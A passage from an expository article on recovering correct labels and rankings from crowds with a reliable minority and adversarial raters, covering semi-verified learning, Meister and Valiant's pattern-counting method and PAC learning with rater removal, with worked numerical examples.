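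Without the nuclear-norm limit, each row of *M* would depend only on that rater's own answers, and adversaries could not affect the reliable raters' rows. But the limit applies to all the rows together. Adversaries can design answers that add many points per unit of nuclear norm, and the algorithm may then fit the reliable rows less well to stay within the limit.

Steinhardt and colleagues bound this effect with Lagrangian duality, which replaces a limit with a penalty. Suppose we remove the cap on the nuclear norm and instead subtract μ points for each unit of it, with μ just large enough to keep the best table within the original cap. A looser cap needs a smaller penalty, and when the penalty is small, the algorithm gains little by sacrificing the reliable rows. The factor 2/ε loosens the cap enough to keep μ at or below ε*r*√(αβ*n*/*m*). This reduces the adversaries' influence but lets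 in more noise.

For the reliable rows, the penalty acts like a small distortion of the ratings. These rows are identical in the ideal solution, so the proof can replace each row's distortion with the average over all of them. The distortion then has rank one, so its overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most μ. The bound would be much larger if the distortion could differ from row to row.

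The distortion can shift at most as many points as its size times the distance between the actual and ideal reliable rows. That distance is at most √(2αβ*nm*), because each of the α*n* rows has a total weight of at most β*m*. Multiplying the two gives √2 × ε × αβ*rn*, a fraction of about 1.4ε of the points the reliable rows could earn. Adding the noise brings the total loss to about 2.4ε, and a somewhat smaller ε reduces it to the target.

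The argument doesn't require the adversaries to follow any pattern. Earlier work on finding groups in networks usually assumed that adversaries could corrupt only a vanishing share of the data or act only in restricted ways. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that restrictions on behavior rule out common strategies, such as rating some items accurately to gain credibility.

### The bounds in numbers

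The table shows the theorem's requirements at α = 0.2, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, along with the lower rates that Steinhardt and colleagues hoped future work would reach.

| | Formula | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Per rater, Theorem 1 | 1/(βα³ε⁴) | 12.5 million |
| Per rater, hoped for in June 2016 | ln(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²) | 1,600 |
| Per rater, hoped for in December 2016 | 1/(αβε²) | 5,000 |
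| By the collector, Theorem 1 | ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²) | 6,200 |

At ten seconds per rating, 12.5 million ratings would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. The collector's 6,200 would take about 17 hours, and the 1,600 that the authors first hoped for would take four and a half. Halving ε multiplies the number of ratings each rater must give by 16, and halving α multiplies it by 8. In one of the six published conference reviews of Steinhardt and colleagues' paper, the reviewer objected that the requirement seems impractical even if α, β and ε are all one half. At those values, the formula requires 256 ratings per rater, and the guarantee allows a loss of half the quality scale.

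The constants could make these numbers much larger. The factor log³(1/δ) in Theorem 2, which Theorem 1 treats as a constant, is about 98 at 99% confidence. The preprint's proof for the scoring step gives explicit constants, which raise the collector's share from 6,200 to about 1.3 million. But the theorem shows only that this many ratings are enough, and the method might work with far fewer. Two reviewers asked for a test on real data, and the conference version doesn't include one.

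The number of ratings required from the collector is much closer to the minimum possible than the number required from the raters. Steinhardt and colleagues show that if α is at most β, any method needs at least about 1/(βε²) ratings from the collector, again ignoring constants. At α = β = ε = 0.1, that minimum is 1,000, and the theorem requires 6,900. Both numbers are much higher than the 13 trusted labels in the earlier example because the task is harder. The collector must rate ten random items, on average, to include one from the top tenth, which accounts for the factor 1/β. The collector's ratings may also be noisy, and detecting a difference of ε between two noisy averages takes about 1/ε² ratings.

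### What a constant workload means

Theorem 2 fixes the number of ratings per item, at 12.5 million in the example, so each rater's workload stays constant only if the number of raters grows in proportion to the number of items. An item cannot get more ratings than there are raters, so even with constants ignored, the guarantee applies only to crowds of at least 12.5 million people and collections at least as large. The 10,000 students would fall short even if every student graded every essay. If the hoped-for 1,600 ratings per essay were enough, each student would need to grade only 16% of the essays.

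The error tolerance ε is also a share of the selection, so the number of mistakes grows with the collection. If items are either good or bad and ε = 0.1, a selection of 1,000 items may contain 100 bad ones, and a selection of a million may contain 100,000. To keep the number of bad items from growing when the collection grows tenfold, the collector has to make ε ten times smaller, which increases each rater's workload 10,000-fold. For this reason, a reviewer with expertise in the field found the constant workload "not very surprising" but liked the paper overall.

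The result for the collector's own workload is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the number of items or raters. Providing 6,200 ratings is 62% of the work of rating 10,000 essays oneself, but only 0.6% of the work of rating a million. If the crowd is less reliable, with α falling from 0.2 to 0.02, the number of ratings the collector must provide rises only from about 6,200 to 8,500, while the number each rater must provide grows a thousandfold.

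The expert reviewer also objected that the algorithm needs to know α and ε. The collector chooses ε, and a lower bound on α is enough, but a low guess increases the number of ratings required. Assuming that 10% of raters are reliable when 20% are multiplies that number by eight. If the guess is too high, the guarantee no longer holds.

The reviewers also doubted some of the applications. Ratings on Yelp and Amazon are largely matters of taste, so it is unclear what a restaurant's "true" quality would be. The theorem defines quality as the collector's own judgment, so one reviewer described the method as a way to find your favorite items with the help of people who share your taste. The expert reviewer argued that a penalty for cheating might deter most students in peer grading, since the instructor could catch cheaters by grading a few papers. Another reviewer questioned the title's reference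 to peer prediction, a field that usually assumes nobody can check any of the answers.

### Later results on related problems

Most progress since 2016 has been on the related problem of finding a hidden group in a network when people outside the group may form any links. This resembles finding the reliable raters, with links in place of ratings. Charikar and colleagues, who call the 2016 paper an early version of their own, solve the problem efficiently if each member has on the order of log(2/α)/α³ links. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt and colleagues reduce this to log(2/α)/α², but their method would take exponential time. At α = 0.2, these formulas give about 290 and 58 links.

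They conjecture that log(2/α)/α² is the true limit for the network problem. If the analogy with ratings holds, 1,600 ratings was probably too optimistic. When α equals β, the June formula grows only as log(1/α)/α, which is below the conjectured limit for small α. The December formula grows as 1/α², which matches that limit except for the logarithmic factor, but this formula also rests on a conjecture about what efficient algorithms can achieve.

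Guruswami and Wang (2025), in *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property*, study a denser version. A network of *n* people contains a hidden group of *s* members who all know each other. Members know outsiders at random, and an adversary chooses which outsiders know each other. The adversary can create decoy groups, so the algorithm returns a list of about *n*/*s* candidate groups.

In 2017, the best efficient algorithm needed *s* to be somewhat above *n*^(2/3). Guruswami and Wang prove that about √(*n* log *n*) is enough, close to the √*n* below which the task is impossible. In a network of a million people, this reduces the smallest group the algorithm can find from over 10,000 members to about 3,700, ignoring constants. The algorithm needs data on whether each pair of people know each other, which corresponds to every rater judging every item, so the result doesn't reduce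 the number of ratings per rater.

Looking for a low-rank table may be unsuitable when each rater gives only a few ratings. Meister and Valiant observe that if each rater judges at most *r* items, some table of rank *r* matches all the ratings exactly, whatever the raters answered. They argue that a low-rank method could distinguish at most about *r* groups of raters, and so is very unlikely to work when α is below 1/*r*.

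## Recovering yes-or-no labels when each rater judges a handful of items

Meister and Valiant avoid this limit by counting combinations of answers instead of looking for a low-rank table. If many raters have judged the same ten items, the collector can count how many of them gave each of the 1,024 possible sequences of yes and no. *A Data Prism* proves that such counts, along with a few trusted labels, can recover nearly all the true labels even when only one rater in a thousand is reliable. The method needs an enormous number of raters. The paper first appeared in 2017, and the version published in 2018 reduces that number in many cases.

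### The threshold

Each rater judges *r* of the *m* items, chosen at random. Each answer from a reliable rater is wrong with probability at most *p*, which is below one half, and these errors are independent. The theorem guarantees that the collector can recover all but a share ε of the labels if the reliable fraction, α, is large enough:

α > 1/(2 − 2*p*)^*r*.

The collector also needs enough raters and some trusted labels on random items, but the number of trusted labels doesn't depend on *m*.

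The formula comes from comparing the share of raters who give the correct pattern of answers with the average share per pattern. Raters can answer *r* yes-or-no questions in 2^*r* ways, so the average share is 1/2^*r*. A reliable rater gets all *r* items right with probability at least (1 − *p*)^*r*, so the correct pattern has a share of at least α(1 − *p*)^*r*, whatever the adversaries do. Above the threshold, this is more than 1/2^*r*, so the correct pattern is more common than average, though not necessarily the most common.

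The table shows how large α has to be.

| Items per rater | Reliable raters never err | They err 10% of the time | They err 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 56% | 83% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 9.5% | 48% |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/357 | 16% |

Giving each rater a few more items makes a large difference when the reliable raters are accurate. When they are right only 60% of the time, the threshold is 16% even with ten items per rater.

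### Why no method can do better

At the threshold, adversaries can make the ratings useless for recovering the correct answers. Suppose each rater judges two items, a quarter of the raters are reliable and never err, and the correct answers for some pair are yes and no. The reliable raters all answer yes-no, and the adversaries split equally among yes-yes, no-yes and no-no. Each pattern then comes from 25% of the raters, and the adversaries could produce the same split whatever the correct answers were.

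The attack also works when reliable raters make mistakes, because they still give no wrong pattern more often than the correct one. The adversaries can therefore add answers until every pattern is equally common. If α is below the threshold, some of the adversaries answer as reliable raters would, and the rest carry out the attack. In each case, even a collector with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from any number of ratings.

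Like the impostors described earlier, these adversaries have to know the true labels and coordinate. Ratings from an ordinary careless crowd may therefore still be useful below the threshold, but this is no longer guaranteed.

### From ratings to constraints

For each group of *r* items, the collector rules out every pattern whose share is at or below the average of 1/2^*r*. Above the threshold, and with enough raters, the correct pattern is always more common than average, so it is not ruled out. At least one other pattern must then be less common than average, so the collector can always rule something out.

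In this example, 30% of the raters are reliable and never err. The correct answers for items 1 and 2 are yes and no.

| Answers to items 1 and 2 | yes, yes | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From reliable raters | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| From adversaries | 15% | 0% | 27% | 28% |
| Total | 15% | 30% | 27% | 28% |

A majority vote would get item 1 wrong, because 55% of the raters say no. The collector instead rules out yes-yes, the only pattern at or below 25%. This leaves three possible patterns, but if either item is a yes, the other must be a no.

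Doing this for every group turns the ratings into a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the solver must choose a value for each item without using any forbidden combination. The true labels are one solution, and the remaining task is to find a solution close to them.

### The algorithm for pairs

When *r* is 2, each ruled-out pattern gives one implication in each direction. For any item, every other item's label therefore follows either from a yes on that item or from a no, so one of these two values determines the labels of at least half the other items. Meister and Valiant call this value "optimistic", because the collector would gain many labels at once if it were true, and they call the opposite value "pessimistic".

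In the six-item example in the table below, the ratings rule out exactly one pattern for each of the 15 pairs. The collector knows every column except the last.

| Item | If yes, then | If no, then | Optimistic | Pessimistic | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 no, 3 yes | 4 no, 5 no, 6 no | no | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 no, 3 yes, 4 no, 5 yes, 6 yes | nothing | yes | no | no |
| 3 | nothing | 1 no, 2 no, 4 yes, 5 no, 6 yes | no | yes | yes |
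| 4 | 1 yes, 2 no, 6 no | 3 yes, 5 no | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | 1 yes, 3 yes, 4 yes, 6 yes | 2 no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | 1 yes, 4 no | 2 no, 3 yes, 5 no | no | yes | no |

The algorithm starts by assuming that every item has its pessimistic value, then uses trusted labels to test this:

1. Check a random sample of the items.
2. If they all have their pessimistic values, accept the pessimistic values for every item.
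3. If one of them has its optimistic value, accept all the labels that follow from it.
4. Repeat with the items that still have no label. When fewer than a share ε/2 are left, guess.

Suppose the collector checks items 2 and 4. Item 2 is a no, as assumed, but item 4 is a yes, its optimistic value. Item 1 is therefore a yes and item 6 is a no, which leaves only items 3 and 5. Between these two, a no on item 3 would settle item 5, and a yes on item 5 would settle item 3, so the pessimistic values are yes for item 3 and no for item 5. The collector checks item 3, finds a yes, and accepts no for item 5. All six labels are now correct after three checks.

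With a small sample, the algorithm can accept wrong values. If the collector had checked items 2 and 3 first, both would have matched, and the algorithm would have accepted the pessimistic values for all six items, even though the values for items 4 and 6 are wrong. Larger samples make this unlikely. If the pessimistic values were wrong on at least 5% of a large collection, 92 random checks would all match less than 1% of the time. Each round settles at least half the remaining items, so about five rounds are enough when ε = 0.1.

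A shared misconception among the reliable raters can do much more damage. Suppose the correct label for item 4 is yes, but all the reliable raters think it is no. The correct pattern may then be missing from every pair that includes item 4, and adversaries can arrange the remaining answers so that a yes on item 4 implies the wrong label for every other item. If the collector checks item 4, the algorithm accepts all those wrong labels. When the reliable raters share a misconception about 1% of the items in a large collection, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one such item. Checking a few of the implied labels would reveal the problem, but the theorem doesn't cover what to do next.

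### Larger groups

With *r* = 3, the ratings rule out at least one pattern for every three items. For example, if they rule out yes-no-yes for items 1, 2 and 3, and item 1 is a yes and item 2 is a no, then item 3 must be a no. For any pair and any third item, at least one of the pair's four patterns determines the third item's label. So one of the four determines the labels of at least a quarter of the other items. The algorithm treats that one as the pair's optimistic pattern and assumes that it is false. Doing this for every pair gives the algorithm a ruled-out pattern for each, so it can proceed as before.

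These new constraints are only assumptions, and some may be wrong. Suppose a check shows that item 1 has its optimistic value. The labels inferred from it depend on assumed constraints, so the collector also checks a sample of those labels. If the sampled labels are all correct, the algorithm accepts the whole set. If one is wrong, say the label for item 2, then items 1 and 2 must have exactly the pattern that the algorithm had assumed they didn't have. That pattern determines the labels of at least a quarter of the other items through constraints that come directly from the ratings, so the collector makes progress either way.

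For larger *r*, the algorithm moves step by step from groups of *r* items down to single items, and returns to larger groups whenever a check fails. In the worst case with *r* = 10, it has to return to a group of nine items, whose labels may determine only 1/512 of the rest.

### How many trusted labels

The fast algorithm needs roughly 4^*r* × ln(1/δ)/ε trusted labels to succeed with probability 1 − δ. One factor of 2^*r* comes from the number of rounds, since each round may settle only a small share of the remaining items. The other comes from the checks, because few of the randomly chosen items have labels that the collector wants to test.

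Meister and Valiant also prove that far fewer, about (*r* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε, are enough if computing time doesn't matter. They credit an anonymous reviewer with the idea. The table compares the two formulas for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants and, for the fast algorithm, logarithmic factors.

| Trusted labels | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 | *r* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast algorithm | 740 | 12,000 | 48 million |
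| Unlimited computing time | 92 | 138 | 276 |

The smaller number comes from a form of list decoding. Because every group of *r* items has at least one forbidden pattern, a 1995 theorem by David Haussler implies that a list of at most *e*(*r* + 1)(2*e*/ε)^*r* labelings contains a close match for every solution to the puzzle. Here *e* is about 2.718, and a close match differs on at most a fraction ε of the items. For *r* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 24,000 labelings, however many items the collection has. The final step uses the trusted labels to choose one labeling from the list.

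Building the list seems to take at least *m*^*r* steps, while the fast algorithm's running time is proportional to *m*. Meister and Valiant leave open whether a method can be nearly as fast and need only a modest number of trusted labels when *r* is large.

In the 2018 version, the fast algorithm's requirement depends on α instead of *r*. A rater who has judged ten items has judged 45 pairs of items, so the collector can ignore larger groups if α is large enough for pairs to work. If reliable raters never err, the factor 4^*r* becomes roughly 1/α².

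### Why a few labels stay uncertain

No method can guarantee that every label is right with only a few trusted labels. Suppose 30% of the raters are reliable, all 10,000 items are yeses, and the adversaries answer so that yes-yes, yes-no and no-yes each make up 30% of the answers on every pair of items. The remaining 10% are no-no, which is less than the reliable raters' share, so the collector can rule out that both items in a pair are noes. At most one item can therefore be a no. But if item 17 were a no, the adversaries could produce the same shares, so the ratings don't show whether any item is a no or which one it is.

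If at most one of 10,000 items is a no, there are 10,001 possible labelings. Checking 100 random items would find a single no only 1% of the time, so the collector has to check most of the collection to be reasonably sure of finding it. Any two of these labelings differ on at most two items, which is well within the tolerance ε. Accuracy within ε is good enough for estimating public taste, but not for finding the one dangerous product among 10,000.

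### How many raters

The collector has to know how common each pattern is, so many raters must judge the same group of items. Because there are so many possible groups, the 2017 version requires on the order of *m*^*r* raters, which for 1,000 items is one million when *r* = 2 and 10³⁰ when *r* = 10.

In the 2018 version, the exponent is the smallest group size for which α is above the threshold. Having raters judge more items than that doesn't increase the number required. The table gives this number for 1,000 items if reliable raters never err, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

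| Reliable fraction α | Smallest group size | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 | 1 million |
| 20% | 3 | 1 billion |
| 10% | 4 | 1 trillion |
| 1% | 7 | 10²¹ |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10³⁰ |

Even a little noise can greatly increase the number of raters needed. If the reliable raters err 10% of the time, the threshold for pairs rises to 31%, so a crowd that is 30% reliable needs groups of three and a thousand times as many raters.

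The ignored factors also matter. With α = 0.3 and no errors, the correct pattern has an expected share of 30%, just above the 25% cutoff. By a standard bound, the collector needs about 2,900 raters per pair to be 99% sure that the correct pattern clears the cutoff on all 499,500 pairs. That is 1.4 billion raters if each judges two items, or 32 million if each judges ten. For comparison, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset of people's preferences among AI-written answers, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. It describes this as the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. The low-rank method of 2016 needs only about as many raters as items, but each rater has to judge far more items.

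Meister and Valiant prove that the number of raters can grow almost in proportion to the number of items under two extra conditions. The collector must be able to choose which items each rater judges, and the adversaries' answers on one group must not depend on which other groups the collector asks about. For pairs, the collector can decide in advance which items to check and concentrate on pairs that include one of them. Without the second condition, adversaries who noticed this could answer so that the checked items all had their pessimistic values while most other items did not, and the collector would accept a largely false set of labels.

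Following chains of implications would also help, but the algorithm doesn't do this. In the six-item example, a yes on item 4 makes item 6 a no, which settles items 3 and 5, so one trusted label would have been enough for all six. Meister and Valiant note that using such chains for *r* = 2 reduces the number of pairs with constraints from about *m*² to about *m*^(3/2), or from a million to 32,000 for 1,000 items. For larger groups, they doubt that an efficient algorithm could work with fewer than *m*^(*r*/2) groups.

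Later work on similar puzzles reaches that number, but with weaker adversaries. In *Efficient Algorithms for Semirandom Planted CSPs at the Refutation Threshold* (2023), an adversary chooses which groups have constraints, but the constraints themselves are random. With slightly more than *m*^(*r*/2) constraints, the algorithm finds a solution that satisfies nearly all of them, though it may still be far from the true labels. *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^(k/2) Threshold* (Basu, 2025) recovers the hidden solution from fewer constraints, but its algorithm takes longer to run and the groups must be random too. Adversarial raters can choose the constraints, so neither result shows that a smaller crowd would be enough. If *m*^(*r*/2) could be reached for ratings, a crowd that is 10% reliable would need constraints on about a million groups of four items instead of a trillion.

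### Extracting one group's opinions from a mixed dataset

The theorem requires only that reliable raters mostly agree with the trusted labels, for whatever reason. Meister and Valiant therefore suggest a second use, which gives the paper its title. The method could separate out the opinions of one cohort, such as the full-time students in the market survey described earlier.

If students are 5% of the customers and all agree with one another, each customer must have rated at least five products. If each student disagrees with the common student opinion 10% of the time, the minimum is six, and at 30% it is nine. Meister and Valiant also give a medical example, in which a large database of health records may not show who has a particular genetic mutation, but a researcher could study a few people known to have it and use the database to infer which conditions are common among carriers.

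Other customers have no reason to disguise the students' opinions and don't react to which questions the collector chooses, so the condition for using a much smaller crowd is more plausible here than with real adversaries. But in an old survey, the collector can no longer choose who rates what, so the pairs or groups that the algorithm needs may be missing.

The dataset must also show which answers came from the same person. With only one yes-or-no answer per person, the threshold is at least one half, so no minority can be recovered. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves a similar result for comparisons between two AI-written answers. If half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every comparison comes out at 50%, however many people take part. The paper also shows that asking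 each person to choose once among three answers can be enough to identify the mix of tastes, assuming people's preferences follow a particular linear model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) finds that pairing each label with just one other from the same person allows a partial correction for differences in taste.

A harder problem is that a cohort may have no common opinion. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities to judge posts containing slurs that members of their own community have reclaimed. On whether to report a post as hate speech, agreement was only 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If yes and no were equally common and raters disagreed only because they made independent errors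 about a shared answer, this level of agreement would imply an error rate of about 30%. The threshold for ten items per rater would then be 3.5%, compared with 0.1% without errors.

That calculation is probably too generous. In interviews, some participants traced their judgments to their own experiences, which suggests lasting differences of opinion and not just noise. If the same students disagree with the majority on many products, they are in effect a second, smaller cohort. Trusted labels collected from both groups would then mix two sets of opinions, and no single labeling would fit both.

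Asking people the same question twice can help distinguish lasting disagreement from noise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that lasting disagreement is proportional to the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives two different answers. Suppose two random students disagree about a product 42% of the time. The disagreement is noise if one student asked twice also gives different answers 42% of the time. If students always repeat their answers, then 70% of them give one answer and 30% give the other.

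Demographic categories may also be a poor way to choose a cohort. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that giving language models a person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve their predictions of how that person would judge a text, while training on the person's own earlier judgments helped considerably. The theorem applies equally to a cohort defined by its answers, so a collector could supply trusted labels from one person and recover the opinions of everyone who tends to agree with that person, if they make up a large enough share of the dataset.

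## Training a classifier while removing bad raters

The methods so far label or rank a fixed collection. Often, though, the collector wants labels to train a classifier, a program that will label items nobody has judged, such as next week's email. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) shows that a reliable minority is easier to use for this purpose, because the collector doesn't need a correct label for every item and can use the answers so far to decide what to ask next and whom to stop asking. The paper assumes that a share α of the raters never err and the rest may answer in any way. Under these assumptions, the collector needs at most 2/α trusted labels, or ten when α = 0.2.

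### Why not collect all the labels first

The method is based on the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner knows a class of possible rules, one of which is always right. It must find, with probability 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new items. This takes about (*d* ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε correctly labeled examples, where *d* (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the class is. With *d* = 10 and ε = δ = 1%, that is about 5,100 examples, ignoring constants.

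The obvious method is to train on the majority vote for each example. If 70% of the raters are perfect, then by a standard bound about 160 votes per example are enough to be 99% sure that all 5,100 majorities are right. If 51% are perfect, the number rises to about 66,000. If fewer than half are perfect, more votes don't help.

A halfspace is a common type of rule that adds up weighted features of an item and compares the total with a cutoff. Finding a good halfspace is easy when the labels are all correct. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) notes that when the labels are only mostly right, the problem becomes computationally intractable unless the learner can assume something about how the items are distributed. Awasthi and colleagues therefore keep the training labels entirely correct and try to reduce the number they need.

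### Lopsided votes and close votes

Suppose all 1,000 members of a crowd judge an item, and 200 of them are perfect. At most 800 can be wrong, so any answer with more than 800 votes must be correct.

If neither answer gets more than 800 votes, each gets at least 200, and the vote doesn't show which is right. The collector then labels the item personally and dismisses everyone who got it wrong. Each of these trusted labels removes at least 200 of the 800 bad raters and no perfect ones, so four are always enough. With 400 perfect raters, one is enough, because it leaves at most 600 people, at least two thirds of them perfect.

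In practice, the collector asks a random sample of raters to label each item and has to allow for sampling error. One way is to accept an answer only if it gets more than a fraction 1 − α/2 of the votes, which is 90% at the start. If no answer does, the collector removes at least α/2 of the crowd, or 100 people here. The table shows the slowest possible progress under this rule.

| Trusted labels used | Raters left | Reliable share (α) | Share of votes needed to accept an answer |
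|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 800 | 25% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 600 | 33% | 83% |
| 6 | 400 | 50% | 75% |
| 7 | 300 | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 200 | 100% | – |

Each label leads to the removal of at least half as many people as there are perfect raters, so the process takes at most 2/α − 2 labels, which is the source of the 2/α figure. The detailed algorithm in Awasthi and colleagues' paper treats an item as contested if the leading answer has at most 95% of the sampled votes, so each removal is guaranteed to remove only a share α/8 of the crowd, or 25 people. The algorithm can stop removing people once three quarters of the crowd is reliable, which may take 30 labels, or about 8/α − 11 for any α.

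The process can also stop early, with most of the bad raters still in the crowd. If votes are no longer close, the remaining bad raters agree with the reliable ones on nearly everything, so their answers do no harm. The collector never has to identify the reliable raters or produce the candidate labelings that a list-decodable method would return.

This approach needs few trusted labels but many raters for each vote. To measure the votes on 700 items to within 2.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, a standard bound requires about 9,500 raters per item, or 6.6 million answers in total. The theory assumes an unlimited crowd in which each rater answers only a handful of questions, so these answers would come from millions of people.

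When the crowd is unlimited, the collector can't remove bad raters by going back to everyone who might take part. Instead, each new rater must first correctly answer all the items that the collector has already labeled. A dismissed rater who returns under a new name faces the same questions. Each rater answers on the order of 1/α questions, including these tests.

### Training three classifiers

Because good votes are expensive, the algorithm collects them only on small samples. It uses an early form of boosting, a technique for combining several mediocre classifiers into a better one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that if three classifiers, each trained on a particular mix of items, have an error rate of *p*, their majority vote has an error rate of at most 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 5%, the majority vote's error rate is at most about 0.7%. In the running example, a classifier with 5% error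 needs only about 700 training items instead of 5,100.

The algorithm works in four steps:

1. Take large votes on a small random sample and train the first classifier.
2. Train a second classifier on a sample in which half the items are ones that the first gets wrong.
3. Train a third on items where the first two disagree.
4. Label new items by a majority vote of the three.

The collector can find the items for step 3 without raters, by running both classifiers on unlabeled items. Finding the items for step 2 is harder because the first classifier is wrong on only one item in 20. Finding 350 of its mistakes by full votes would mean voting on 7,000 items, which would cancel the savings.

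Awasthi and colleagues instead filter the items first. They ask raters about an item one at a time, and drop the item as soon as most of the answers so far agree with the first classifier. Suppose 70% of the raters are perfect. If the classifier is right about an item, the first answer is enough to drop it at least 70% of the time, and dropping it takes at most 2.5 answers on average. If the classifier is wrong, only the other 30% of raters can agree with it, and there is at least a four in seven chance that agreeing answers are never in the majority. The item then stays, and only the items that stay get a full vote.

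This keeps the average number of answers per training example constant as the number of examples grows, and no rater answers more than one question. But this result is for small ε. In the running example with 70% perfect raters, the full votes account for most of the answers until ε falls to about 1%. At α = 0.2, the paper's formula for the total puts that point near 0.003%, again ignoring constants.

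When α is below one half, contested items can also cause the filter to make mistakes. The algorithm first takes votes on about ln(1/δ)/ε random items. If any vote is close, it uses a trusted label, removes the raters who were wrong and starts again. If no vote is close, contested items are probably rare enough (at most about ε/4 of all items) for the second classifier to tolerate. Bad raters can therefore still lie about very rare items without being caught.

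### When reliable raters make mistakes

Nearly everyone makes mistakes, but Awasthi and colleagues show that learning is harder without the assumption that raters are perfect. If every rater follows the same slightly wrong rule, nothing in their answers reveals the correct rule, and learning becomes as hard as learning from arbitrarily noisy labels.

Comparing raters' answers can separate good raters from bad ones if good raters are a majority and the two groups' error rates differ enough. Suppose good raters err on at most 5% of items and bad ones on at least 20%. Two good raters then disagree on at most 10% of items, while a good and a bad rater disagree on at least 15%. The collector compares random pairs of raters, links those who disagree on less than 12.5% of items, and keeps the largest linked group. If good raters were a minority, the largest group could consist of colluders.

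Zeng and Shen's *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021 preprint, published at a conference in 2023) covers the case where reliable raters are a minority and sometimes make mistakes. It assumes Massart noise, meaning that a reliable rater mislabels each item with a probability that may vary by item but never exceeds a limit η. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) equivalently describes this noise as an adversary falsifying whichever labels it chooses from a randomly selected share η. As before, the collector uses trusted labels on contested items, removes the raters who were wrong and starts again.

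Their guarantee requires η to be below α/16, which is 1.25% at α = 0.2. The limit is this low because of how Awasthi and colleagues' rule removes raters. If everyone is honest but errs 10% of the time, the leading answer gets about 90% of the votes on every item. That is below the 95% needed, so every item looks contested. Each trusted label then removes a random tenth of the crowd, and the remaining raters are no more accurate than before.

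Adversaries can also make removals hurt the reliable raters. Take the crowd of 1,000 again, with 200 reliable raters, and suppose a trusted label removes only the guaranteed 25 people:

| Error rate of reliable raters | Reliable raters removed | Reliable share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20.5% |
| 1.25% | 2.5 on average | 20.3% |
| 5% | 10 on average | 19.5% |

At 5%, the removal makes the crowd worse. At 1.25%, the crowd improves, but it would take up to 44 trusted labels instead of 30 to reach three quarters, and a reliable rater would have only a 57% chance of passing all 44 tests.

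Ordinary error rates are well above this limit of α/16. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, two annotators independently labeled 200 items under the same written criteria and agreed on 88.5%. If they were choosing between two answers and made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 6% of the time. The limit is only 6.25% even with no bad raters, so about 98% of the crowd would have to be reliable for a 6% error rate to fall below it.

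The guarantee therefore applies mainly to questions that careful people almost never get wrong, such as whether a photograph shows a bicycle. It probably doesn't cover essay grading or content moderation. But the limit reflects the worst case, and reliable raters can make more errors if the attack is cruder. If a contested item splits the crowd in half, one trusted label removes 500 people. Even if reliable raters are wrong 10% of the time, their share of the crowd then rises from 20% to 36%.

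A collector could also dismiss only people who fail several tests. This would save many good raters, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and adversaries could exploit it by having different members of their group lie about each item, so that no one fails often enough to be dismissed.

### Asking which of two items ranks higher

Zeng and Shen also reduce the number of labels by asking raters to compare items. This works for threshold rules, where each item has a hidden score and the label is yes if the score is above a cutoff. Many people find it easier to pick the better of two essays than to decide whether one essay deserves a pass.

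Suppose the collector needs pass-or-fail labels for 1,000 essays. Raters first put the essays in order by comparing pairs, which takes about 10,000 comparisons. They then judge whether the middle essay passes. If it does, so does every better essay, and the cutoff must lie in the lower half. Repeatedly halving the range finds the cutoff after about ten labels instead of 1,000. Many raters must still vote on each comparison and each label.

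*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) proves that adding pairwise comparisons reduces the number of labels needed exponentially, while the total number of questions stays about the same. This result requires most raters to be reliable, but the semi-verified version also works when only a minority are. Adversaries can lie about comparisons too, so a close vote on a comparison requires a trusted answer, just as a close vote on a label does. The collector saves money only if comparisons are cheaper than labels.

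The method also assumes that there is a single order. If one grader cares about style and another about evidence, both may be consistent and still disagree on a large share of pairs. Zeng and Shen's model would have to treat one of them as unreliable.

### Why false labels are easier to handle than false items

In both papers, the collector chooses the items and the adversaries control only their answers. Charikar and colleagues' original version of semi-verified learning is harder because adversaries can make up whole data points.

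A company training a spam filter could face either problem. If it gathers emails and pays a crowd to label them, it can show each email to as many raters as it likes. The reliable minority then votes on every email, so a wrong answer can get at most a 1 − α share of the votes. If users instead submit labeled emails, spammers can submit thousands of fake ones that no reliable rater has seen. The company can pay a crowd to check the labels, but the fake emails may still look very different from the ones the filter will have to sort.

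A method that rejects fabricated items has to assume something about what real items look like. Chen and colleagues' theorem, for example, assumes they follow a bell-shaped distribution. If bad raters can only give false labels, the collector needs no such assumption and can make ε as small as the budget allows, even if α stays at 0.2.

### If the assumptions fail

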